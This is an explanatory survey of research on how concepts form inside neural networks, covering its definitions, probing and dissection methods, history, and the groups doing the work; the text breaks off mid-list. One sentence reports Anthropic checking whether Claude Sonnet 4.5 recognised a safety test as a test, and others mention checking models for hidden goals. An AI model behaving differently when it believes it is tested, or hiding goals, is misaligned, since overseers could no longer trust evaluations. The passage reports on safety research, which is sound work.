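# Research on how concepts form inside deep neural networks, and who does it

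## What "concept" and "abstraction" mean in research on neural networks

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. To build one that tells cats from dogs, a developer supplies photographs with the right answers and lets the program adjust itself. Nobody gives it a definition of fur, ears or paws. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied whether a trained network nevertheless contains something that works like a concept, such as fur, and if so, how it formed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites work from 1986 in which Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn internal representations whose individual units encode features a person can interpret.

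Researchers in language processing and in computer vision long pursued related questions about neural networks separately. According to Barez and colleagues, they now increasingly gather under the name "mechanistic interpretability", the study of a network's internal mechanisms. Neuroscientists and philosophers also study concepts in neural networks. These groups have no common vocabulary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the literature lacks a precise definition of "concept". "Abstraction" has at least three meanings in the literature. As a starting point, a concept is a property that many inputs share, such as "striped" or "plural", and that a network may represent.

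### Layers, neurons and activations

A network consists of layers, and each layer does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before it. A photograph enters as a grid of colour values. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies some of those values by its own set of numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common function, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

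A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input. A layer with three neurons might give (0.2, 0, 1.7) for one photograph and (0, 0.9, 1.6) for another. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons. "Neuron" can mean either the unit that does the sum or its entry in the list.

Before training, the weights are random and the network's answers are useless. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For a language model, the right answer is the next piece of text. The developers choose the examples and the measure of error, and the training process determines what the network comes to represent internally. Researchers often save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. They can find out when a concept appeared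 by comparing early checkpoints with late ones.

Researchers can also interfere with a network. One way is ablation, in which they set a neuron or a group of neurons to zero, or to some neutral value, and look at what changes in the output. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes an image generator that produced scenes with fewer trees after researchers removed the units that represented trees.

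### A concept as a direction

Lee and colleagues describe the neuron as the smallest part of a network that can represent a concept, but the representation can also involve a whole layer. In that case, researchers usually treat the layer's activation as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so a change from one activation to another has a direction.

Suppose a layer of two neurons gives (5, 4) for "king", (2, 3) for "queen", (4, 2) for "man" and (2, 1) for "woman". King minus queen is (3, 1), and man minus woman is (2, 1). Both differences come from changing only the gender. To see whether the two differences, treated as arrows, point the same way, researchers compute their cosine similarity. They multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the lengths of both arrows.

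(3 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √5) = 7 / 7.07 = 0.99

A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. Here the arrows are about eight degrees apart, so it makes sense to speak of one concept direction for gender. With only two neurons, a value this high could easily arise by chance. In a layer of 768 neurons, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.99 would be hard to explain by chance.

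The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks represent many high-level concepts in this way. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) point out that many methods for detecting a concept inside a network, or for steering the network's behaviour, assume that such directions exist.

### Four working definitions of "concept"

In much of the research, a concept is in practice a set of labelled examples. "Striped" is whatever the pictures in a folder of striped things have in common. The definition of a concept can be quite loose. *FaCT* (2025), a paper on explaining the decisions of image classifiers, asked survey participants to rate how interpretable they found 46 collections of images. The instructions explained only that a concept could be a colour, a pattern such as stripes, or something more complex such as eyes, windows or sand on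 the beach.

Zhang and colleagues formalize this view. They treat a human concept as one set of inputs and the inputs that activate a neuron as another, and they say the network has learned the concept to the degree that the two sets match. They distinguish three grades of match. Detection requires only that the neuron, or a group of neurons active together, responds to every example of the concept, so a neuron that responds to both tigers and cars detects "tiger". Separation also requires that nothing else in the data activates it. Approximation requires the sets to match closely even in regions of the input space where the data has no examples.

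Other researchers identify the concept with its direction. A direction and a cut-off together pick out a set of examples. In the invented example, the direction (3, 1) scores each word by multiplying its first number by 3 and adding the second, so "king" gets 19, "man" 14, "queen" 9 and "woman" 7. A cut-off of 10 picks out king and man, which looks like "male", while a cut-off of 15 picks out only king. This is why Zhang and colleagues hold that a direction by itself does not specify a concept that a person can interpret. Researchers can also go from examples to a direction. For example, they can train a simple classifier to tell the activations of striped things from those of other things, then take the direction at right angles to its boundary.

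Both approaches need somebody to name the concept in advance. Researchers who want to avoid this treat a concept as an item in a learned dictionary. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum is close to the original activation and most items stay at zero for any one input. Afterwards, a person looks at the inputs for which an item is most active and tries to name it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, object that the relation between these items and human concepts is unclear, which leaves no principled way to test whether an item has captured a concept.

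Liu and colleagues define a concept as a hidden variable with a fixed number of possible values. They suppose that a hidden process first sets variables such as tense, plurality and sentiment, then produces text that fits them. The network receives only the text. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) likewise treats concepts as hidden random variables on which the network's activations depend. These definitions are attractive because they give researchers a correct answer to compare the network with. Researchers know that answer for an artificial dataset in which they chose every shape and colour, but for text from the internet they have to assume that a neat list of hidden variables exists.

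The definition of a concept affects what researchers count as a finding. Someone who starts with one folder of tiger images and one of car images will report that the neuron in the example above mixes up two concepts. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the tigers and cars together form one of the network's own concepts, which people have no word for. A claim that a network "has" some number of concepts therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers counted them.

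### Three senses of "abstraction"

The meaning of "abstraction" is just as unsettled. Often it means ignoring variation that does not matter for the task. For example, a chair seen from the front looks little like the same chair seen from above, but a network that classifies furniture has to give both views the same label. Computer vision researchers call such irrelevant variables, including position, size and rotation, "nuisance variables".

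Abstraction can also mean grouping narrow categories under broad ones, such as tabbies and Siamese under "cat", or cats and dogs under "animal". *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* (2016) uses the word this way, for one symbol or encoding element that stands for a broader range of specific cases, with such elements nested across the layers of a network. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz compares this to colour words. Languages with few colour terms divide the same palette into larger regions than languages with many, and research he recounts explains the difference as a trade-off between accuracy and compression. He suggests that limited space inside a network may shift its categories in a similar way, but adds that methods for studying this are scarce.

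In the third sense, which comes from neuroscience, a representation is abstract if a concept keeps the same direction across contexts. Yang and colleagues measure the direction from circle to square among red items, measure it again among blue items, and use the cosine similarity of the two as the abstraction score. The 0.99 for gender is such a score, with royalty and commoners as the contexts. Under mild assumptions, a shape classifier trained only on red items makes fewer mistakes on blue ones when the score is higher. Perfect scores seem to be uncommon. In a convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on images of simple 3D shapes, the score did not rise steadily during training, and it levelled off well below 1.

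A network can be abstract in one of these senses and not in another. For example, a layer might have two neurons, one encoding shape and the other colour. The shape direction is the same for red and blue items, so the layer has a perfect abstraction score of 1. But it has not discarded colour, and it does not group squares and circles into a broader category.

### What a philosophical theory would add

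None of the four working definitions specifies what a network must be able to do to possess a concept, but philosophers have proposed conditions. Räz starts from a distinction that goes back to Gottlob Frege, between a concept's extension (the things that fall under it) and its meaning. A network that picks out all the cats in a pile of photographs captures the extension of "cat". To capture part of the meaning, it must also represent some of the inferences that the concept supports, such as that a cat is an animal, has a head and four legs, and usually has fur. Räz objects that the usual detection methods specify concepts through instances, which leaves the meaning open. Some philosophers also require objective standards of correctness and agreement between people about how to apply the concept.

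Most of the technical studies proceed without such a theory. Part of the reason must be convenience, since it is easier to compute overlap, accuracy or cosine similarity than to establish whether a network possesses a meaning. Temperament also seems to play a part. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), which classified how machine-learning research treats representations, found that the research consistently leans towards usefulness over truth. It adds that, for many practitioners, it is unclear what it would even mean for a matrix of weights to be "true". An engineer who wants to remove a fault from a network can make good progress with a direction that works, whatever its philosophical standing.

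### Buckner's "transformational abstraction"

In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner made the main attempt to connect the two sides. He begins with a puzzle from John Locke, who held that knowledge comes from experience. People see only particular triangles, each with its own size and angles, so it is unclear how they form a general idea of a triangle, which must fit all of them although their features contradict one another. George Berkeley and David Hume thought that no such idea exists and that people reason with particular triangles as stand-ins, but neither could explain how the mind selects suitable ones.

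Buckner finds a mechanism for abstraction in convolutional networks, the dominant type in image recognition when he wrote. These networks alternate two operations. A filter checks every place in the image for a small pattern, such as an edge. A pooling unit then takes the results from several neighbouring places and passes on only the largest. If the results at four neighbouring places are 0.1, 0.9, 0 and 0.2, the pooling unit passes on 0.9, and it passes on the same number if the edge moves one place over within the group. The next layer therefore receives the information that there is an edge in that area, but not its exact position. Buckner considers this the step of "leaving out" irrelevant detail that the classical empiricists needed but never explained.

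The small tolerances add up over many layers. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscience, in which the activations for different categories start out tangled like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and each layer unfolds them a little until a flat boundary can separate them. The general idea of a triangle is then a region of this unfolded space rather than a picture, so it need not have contradictory features. Buckner calls this process "transformational abstraction". By his definition, one format is more abstract than another, for a given range of tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation in those tasks. He answers Hume by arguing that a network can also run roughly the reverse operations to produce particular examples, and he cites networks that generated pictures of new chairs.

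Buckner himself reports a finding that fits poorly with the idea of abstraction as leaving out detail. The deepest layers can hold the most accessible information about nuisance properties such as position. He leaves open whether such networks could reach concepts like number or logical validity. Adversarial examples complicate the comparison with human vision, because a little added noise, almost invisible to people, can make a network confidently give the wrong label. The University of Houston (2018), where he taught, reported that he had concluded these networks suggest human knowledge stems from experience, whereas in the paper he claims to model one important component of intelligence.

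Buckner also says outright that he is not trying to show that networks have concepts in Frege's demanding sense. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that he takes no position on whether the abstractions are located in single units or match human concepts, which is what most of the experiments try to measure.

The usual language models do not use this kind of pooling, so the account does not apply to them without changes. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose a framework that sorts evidence from inside language models into tiers of understanding. They argue that this evidence undermines the view that the models merely imitate, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. They also find that, unlike human thinking, the models use several dissimilar mechanisms in parallel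 for the same task.

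## Who studies concept formation in neural networks

Most people who study concepts in neural networks are computer scientists. They work at universities, at AI companies and at small research organisations, several of which focus on AI safety. Fewer come from neuroscience, mathematics and philosophy. The field grew out of communities that often did not read each other's work, which helps explain why it lacks a common vocabulary.

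### Connectionism and word embeddings

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular network designs could represent. Their results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research, according to Barez and colleagues. Interest returned in the 1980s with connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple units. Hinton's 1986 work belongs to this period, as does Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of a network that read sentences one word at a time. Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of activations varies most, and then followed how the activation moved along those directions with each new word.

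In the 2010s, many language researchers turned to word embeddings, which give every word its own list of numbers. Word2vec, a program published in 2013, popularized arithmetic with these lists, as in the earlier example of king and queen. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of research on language models, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write that the enthusiasm soon faded. Critics pointed out that some of the interesting properties of embeddings were unrelated to how systems using them behaved, and that the geometry depended heavily on how common a word was, rather than on its meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe think these criticisms still apply to current methods that rely on correlation alone.

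### Vision and language research in the 2010s

Computer vision researchers began looking inside deep networks almost as soon as the networks worked well. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualized the filters of AlexNet, a convolutional network, and found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, traces work on named concepts to a 2017 method by David Bau and colleagues that matched single filters with concepts from a fixed list. In 2018, two other teams matched concepts with directions in activation space, and in 2019 another team replaced the list with a program that grouped similar image patches into candidate concepts.

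Language researchers built up a parallel field from about 2016. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties such as tense from a network's activations, and looked for individual neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL gave the subject its own conference track in 2020. But language was still a side topic at general machine-learning conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count showing that at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers in 2020 cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

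### Mechanistic interpretability

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of online articles by researchers at OpenAI. At the time, vision researchers usually explained a network's decision with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. Doubts about these maps were growing, and Olah wanted a name that would set his work apart. He and his colleagues studied how neurons and the weights between them combine into "circuits" that carry out a recognizable step of the computation. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, where some of the other researchers joined him, and in 2021 the group switched from image classifiers to language models.

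By then, language researchers had worked on similar questions for about five years. Many of the people who followed Olah's group into the subject came from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning. Often they had read arguments that language models could threaten human survival, and they hoped that understanding the models better would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they shared most of their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against formal publication because it might help others build more dangerous systems. Many language researchers did not know that this community existed.

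When the newcomers began submitting papers to academic conferences, language researchers complained publicly that these papers reinvented probes and other established tools. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same dispute and adds the mechanistic researchers' reply that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe presented their history at BlackboxNLP, the older community's workshop, so it probably leans towards that community's view, though they credit the newcomers with most of the field's new popularity.

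This dispute has left the term "mechanistic" without a clear meaning. In the strict sense, research is mechanistic only if it shows that something inside the network causes a change in the output. Others use the word for any study of a network's internals, for the work of Olah's successors, or for all research on interpreting AI systems. A popular guide to the field by Neel Nanda classed a technique that copies activations from one input to another as mechanistic, but excluded the paper it credited with the technique. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability research seemed to be mainly the authors' social network.

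It is also unclear how far the label has spread. *Unboxing the Black Box* states that academics have not widely adopted it, whereas Barez and colleagues describe separate communities converging under it. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on the topic across three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before. Some of the increase may come from researchers relabeling work they were already doing, since Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many language researchers adopted the term to join the discussion.

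### What the surveys cover

Schwalbe reviewed more than thirty methods for finding concepts in image networks, along with fifteen collections of labelled images for testing them. She worked at Continental, a supplier to the car industry, and the German economics ministry paid for part of the research through two projects on AI for vehicles. She defines a concept as any notion that people can describe in natural language and attach as a label to an image or part of one. This definition suits the car industry, where a network that detects pedestrians outputs only "person", but a safety inspector may want to know whether its inner layers also represent heads and legs.

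Lee and colleagues at the University of Hamburg objected that Schwalbe's review covered only vision and that a similar one by Hassan Sajjad and colleagues covered only language. Their short 2023 survey covers both. It sorts methods by whether they look for concepts in single neurons or in whole layers. The Hamburg group wants to connect neural networks with systems that reason by explicit rules. In one project they describe, a program detects "long train" and "freight train" in a network's activations, then applies a rule to conclude that the picture shows a long freight train.

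A team at the Politecnico di Torino approached the subject from the side of the user who wants an explanation. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work from 2017 to July 2023 and sorted the methods into nine categories. They distinguish four types of concept, which they illustrate with a bird classifier:

- a symbolic concept is an attribute that people defined, such as "beak";
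- an unsupervised concept is a cluster the network formed by itself, such as green birds;
- a prototype is a typical training example or part of one, such as a picture of a hooked beak;
- a textual concept is a phrase from a description of the class, such as "a bird with bright feathers".

Poeta and colleagues left out papers that used the word "concept" without a working definition. They drew mainly on leading conferences and journals. Most mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums until mid-2023, so their search would have missed it.

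In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide this research by where it starts. In concept-based work, researchers start with a list of concepts and look for the parts of the network that correspond to them. In reverse engineering, they start by taking the network apart, then work out what each part does and test whether they were right. Sharkey and colleagues defend reverse engineering on the ground that networks and people often solve the same problem differently. For example, some image classifiers recognized fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, which a researcher testing only for fins and scales would have missed.

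### Groups active in 2025 and 2026

The author lists of two large papers partly show who does this work. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, nine of whom listed a university affiliation. The others worked at companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire (Tom McGrath), or at organisations such as Apollo Research and EleutherAI. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors, 18 of whom listed a university. Only Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University appear on both lists.

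The year after each institution is the year of the publication that lists the affiliation. Few groups officially define "concept", so the last column gives the working definition in typical work by the people named.

| Institution | People | Kind of evidence | What serves as a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey | Features learned by sparse autoencoders, and interventions on them | An item in a learned dictionary |
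| Google DeepMind (2025) | Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy | Probes, steering, searches for circuits | A direction in the activations |
| Northeastern University (2025) | David Bau, Eric Todd | Comparison of neurons with labelled images, interventions | A set of labelled image regions, or a vector that carries a task |
| MIT (2025) | Max Tegmark | Linear probes | A direction that separates labelled examples |
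| Harvard University (2025) | Martin Wattenberg | Probes, tests of what neurons respond to | A direction in the activations |
| Pr(AI)²R group (2025) | Atticus Geiger | Interventions that compare a network with a causal model | A variable in the causal model |
| Timaeus and University of Melbourne (2025) | Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet | Mathematical measures of stages in training | A structure that forms at one of those stages |
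| Politecnico di Torino (2025) | Eleonora Poeta, Gabriele Ciravegna | Survey of explanation methods | Any of the four types in its survey |
| Tel Aviv University (2026) | Mor Geva | Translation of activations into words, tracing of information between layers | A vector that researchers can read as words |
| Boston University (2026) | Naomi Saphra | Comparison of checkpoints | A linguistic property, such as syntax |
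| EleutherAI (2026) | Stella Biderman | Comparison of checkpoints, studies of training data | A feature or mechanism that researchers follow through training |
| New York University Abu Dhabi and Dalhousie University (2026) | Hassan Sajjad | Analysis of single neurons in language models | A labelled linguistic property |

Affiliations in this field go out of date quickly. Saphra was at Harvard's Kempner Institute in 2024, and Belinda Li gave both MIT and Anthropic as her affiliation in 2026. The table also omits most of the philosophers. One group works alongside computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call for philosophers to become permanent partners in the research, partly to clarify its concepts.

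### Access, funding and places of publication

Researchers need access to a network's internals to ablate a neuron, but users of a commercial chatbot usually see only its output. Companies can examine their own products. Anthropic, for example, searched the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that the model recognized a safety test as a test, then suppressed those signs to see how its behaviour changed. Outside researchers depend largely on models whose weights are public. They can share the work of studying these models. In 2024, for instance, EleutherAI announced that it would release sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B, a public language model. Even with full access, analysing the largest models in detail requires a great deal of computing power.

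Funding sources differ too. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, have given millions of dollars to mechanistic research. A training programme called MATS has brought in many newcomers from other fields since 2021. Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that some of this support could disappear if people concerned about catastrophic risk from AI decide that interpretability does little to reduce it. Research with public or industrial funding, such as Schwalbe's, would be less at risk.

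Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work on its own website. Other mechanistic researchers now submit to general machine-learning conferences or set up new workshops. They have mostly stayed away from the specialized language venues, partly because of an ACL rule on preprints that has since been dropped. The Torino survey, by contrast, appeared in an academic journal. Readers who rely on academic databases will miss part of the field. *Mechanist* (2026), which built a searchable map of mechanistic research, had to add blogs that those databases do not index. Work on company sites and blogs may be careful, but it has often not been peer reviewed. Barez and colleagues mark this difference by colour in their overview of the field.

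### Different aims

Researchers look for different concepts depending on their aims. Schwalbe and the Torino team want explanations that an inspector or a user can follow, so a concept without a name in ordinary language is of limited use to them. Someone checking whether a model has a hidden goal cannot rely on a list of familiar concepts, because the goal may not be on it.

Safety researchers also disagree about how fully they need to understand networks. Nanda and others advocate "pragmatic" interpretability, which uses whatever works on a well-chosen practical task, including methods that ignore the network's internals. Leo Gao argues for an "ambitious" version because he thinks partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden fault, though he accepts that current tools are far from giving a complete account. Barez and colleagues list four further approaches. Two of them study how a network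 changes during training, one to explain the process and the other to predict and control the result. In the third, researchers ask models to report on their own workings, and in the fourth, they use AI systems to automate the analysis.

Researchers also have many motives other than safety. Some are simply curious, and they can observe and change every internal state of a network, which they can't do with a brain. Others hope to learn from the network, for instance from a chess or Go program that has found ideas its developers did not anticipate. Researchers with a background in neuroscience and mathematics, such as Yang, Saxe and Latham with their abstraction score, often want a general theory of why a representation takes the form it does. They tend to use small networks, where they can control the data and work out the answer on paper.

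### How much the communities cite one another

Available counts suggest that ideas travel between fields. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) found that language researchers build on interpretability findings. It analysed 185,384 publications, starting from the two major language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 people in the field. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) reports growing numbers of citations across disciplines and of papers with authors from several disciplines.

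These results concern the influence of interpretability on language processing as a whole, or the spread of explainable AI beyond computer science, so they do not show whether mechanistic researchers neglect earlier work on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe base the charge of neglect mainly on public complaints about individual papers and on popular guides for newcomers, whose reading lists often start in 2021 or 2022.

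## Testing trained networks for concepts that people have named

The simplest way to look for a concept in a network is to pick one that people have already named and check whether a neuron or a direction in a layer responds to it and to little else.

### Matching neurons with parts of images

Each filter in a convolutional network produces a coarse map of where its pattern occurs in an image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each filter as one neuron and used these maps to label neurons automatically. They put together a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The procedure has four steps:

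1. Run every image through the network and record each neuron's map.
2. For each neuron, choose a cut-off that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and mark the region above the cut-off.
4. Compare this region with the labelled region for every concept.

The measure of agreement is called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of the regions

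Suppose a neuron's active regions cover 10,000 pixels across the collection, the regions labelled "lamp" cover 8,000, and 3,000 pixels belong to both. Then 15,000 pixels belong to at least one of the two, and the IoU is 3,000 / 15,000 = 0.2. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, they assigned the neuron the one with the highest IoU.

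To find out whether the labels made sense, the researchers showed people the image patches that most activated each neuron in a version of AlexNet that classified places. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, partly because the collection had few suitable names for simple patterns.

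Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons match human concepts more often than arbitrary directions in a layer, since a long enough list of concepts might include a match for any direction. They randomly rotated the axes of the last convolutional layer, making each new "neuron" a mixture of all 256 old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%, which showed that single neurons matched human concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures did. The next layer can undo such a rotation exactly, so the network would classify images just as well without this alignment.

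The training task strongly affected the number and kind of detectors in a network. Networks that classified places had more detectors than networks that classified objects, possibly because one scene contains many objects. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. Bau and colleagues suspected that neurons come to represent whatever the task requires.

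In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied a similar procedure to VGG-16, a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One neuron responded to airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar". Its IoU was only 9%, but a cut-off on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different set of photographs with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

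*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* finds these overlaps unimpressive. It points out that even the best examples in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of at most 30%, and that in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of neurons exceed 4%. The cut-off partly explains these low scores. If a neuron can be active at no more than 0.5% of positions and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 10%, even if the neuron is never active outside the concept. A low IoU therefore doesn't rule out a good detector, and the test on new photographs is more informative.

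### Reading a concept from a whole layer

Network dissection can miss a concept that is spread over many neurons. A linear probe uses the whole activation. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant that sets the cut-off. With w = (3, 1) and b = −10, the earlier activation for "king", (5, 4), gives a total of 9 and a probability of more than 0.999 that the word is male. The activation for "queen", (2, 3), gives −1 and a probability of 0.27. In practice a program learns w and b from labelled examples, without changing the network. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on examples they didn't use to train it.

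A probe with thousands of weights does not show which neurons matter. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore trained sparse probes, each limited to a fixed number of neurons, from 256 down to one. They tested seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, for more than 100 properties, including the language of a text, a word's part of speech and a person's occupation.

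Some single neurons were very specific. One was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other programming languages. Another was active on French text. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero in the smallest model, the average prediction error on French rose by 8%, with little effect on other languages. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many of these neurons, zeroing one raised the error by only 0.2%.

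Larger models tended to need fewer neurons to represent a programming language or a fact about a person. Size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words. Gurnee and colleagues also argue that a larger model can split a broad property into narrower ones. For example, it might replace one neuron for capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for the broad property would then need more neurons.

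### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Language models learn from human writing and most image classifiers learn from human labels, so finding human concepts in them may not be surprising. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied a network trained without human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

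McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a number to every chess position. A simple one gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complex ones, such as king safety and mobility, from the hand-written formulas in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They also wrote 116 of their own, including forks and pins. They collected positions from 100,000 human games and trained a separate probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many checkpoints across its million training steps. Each probe used up to 100,000 positions, with a penalty that pushed most of its 16,384 weights towards zero.

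For a concept with a range of values, they measured success by r²:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

If the squared errors add up to 20 and the squared differences from the average add up to 100, r² is 0.8. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

For many concepts, the probes did better on AlphaZero's internal activations than on the raw description of the board. A second training run gave very similar results. In both runs, many concepts became readable at about the same time, early in training, when the program's choice of moves was changing rapidly. McGrath and colleagues also tried to use the human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who was winning. Early in training, this estimate depended mainly on material, meaning the value of the pieces on the board. King safety and mobility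 became important only later.

These results are good evidence that a network can learn information people care about without copying it from them, but they do not show that AlphaZero thinks about chess as a grandmaster does. The probes tended to recover the concepts only partly, and McGrath and colleagues say that their method measures correlation, not causation. The positions also came from human games, so the probes may do less well on positions from AlphaZero's own games. A later project, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not yet know and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them.

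### Ambition, envy and other abstract concepts

Probes might be used to monitor language models while they run. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and tested them on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. All seven are small by current standards, with at most 9 billion weights.

To make the examples, the researchers took sentences from old books. For each sentence, they had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write two texts with the same structure, one that expressed the concept and one that didn't. In one pair for ambition, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while a woman posts that her followers need to see something. GPT-4o then labelled all the texts in a separate step, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels, which left between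 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept. They checked GPT-4o's labels against at least 360 examples that students had labelled by hand, and more than 90% matched.

The probe usually read the activation for the last word of a text. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed each activation to a shorter list of numbers before training the probe, to see how many numbers it needed. The table gives the accuracy for ambition in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers.

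| Layer | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

They also used GPT-4o to write 50 stories of 32 sentences for each concept. The concept appeared in only two sentences of each story, which linked one paragraph to the next. For the stories about ambition, the probe's average output was above 0.5 in those two sentences and below 0.5 elsewhere.

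### Whether a readable concept belongs to the network

The raw input contains all the information that the network receives, and no layer can add to it, so a successful probe does not by itself show that the network has the concept. But a layer can make information easy to extract. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture whose pixels have been scrambled reversibly, which still contains the same information but is much harder for people to use. A probe is therefore most convincing when it clearly beats the same kind of probe on the raw input, as many of the chess probes did.

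The comparison is less favourable for ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the lists of numbers that Llama-3-8B assigns to words before its first layer, where neighbouring words don't yet affect them. A probe on this average reached 87%, only a few points below the best results in the table. So word choice alone is enough to identify ambition in most of these short texts, despite the effort to keep the pairs alike.

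Another worry is that the probe itself learns the concept from activations that contain only the information needed to work it out. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test for this in 2019. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried two such controls. They trained probes on random labels and on activations from random words, then tested them on the real examples. Accuracy fell to about 50% in every layer of every model. This makes errors in the experiment less likely, but almost any probe would fail such a test, because random training data contain no information about ambition. A harder control would give every word a fixed random label and test whether the probe can predict those labels in new sentences. If it could do that well, its success with a real concept would be weaker evidence that the activations already represent that concept. The small probes in the table are better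 evidence, since a probe with 40 weights has little capacity to learn a concept itself. Abdelwahab and colleagues accept that some of the accuracy may still come from the probe.

Correlated properties cause trouble even for the smallest probes. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the other examples are all names of people outside politics, the probe may pick up political content in general. If they are random words, it may pick up names of people. They ran into this problem repeatedly:

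- A neuron they had found by probing for hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.
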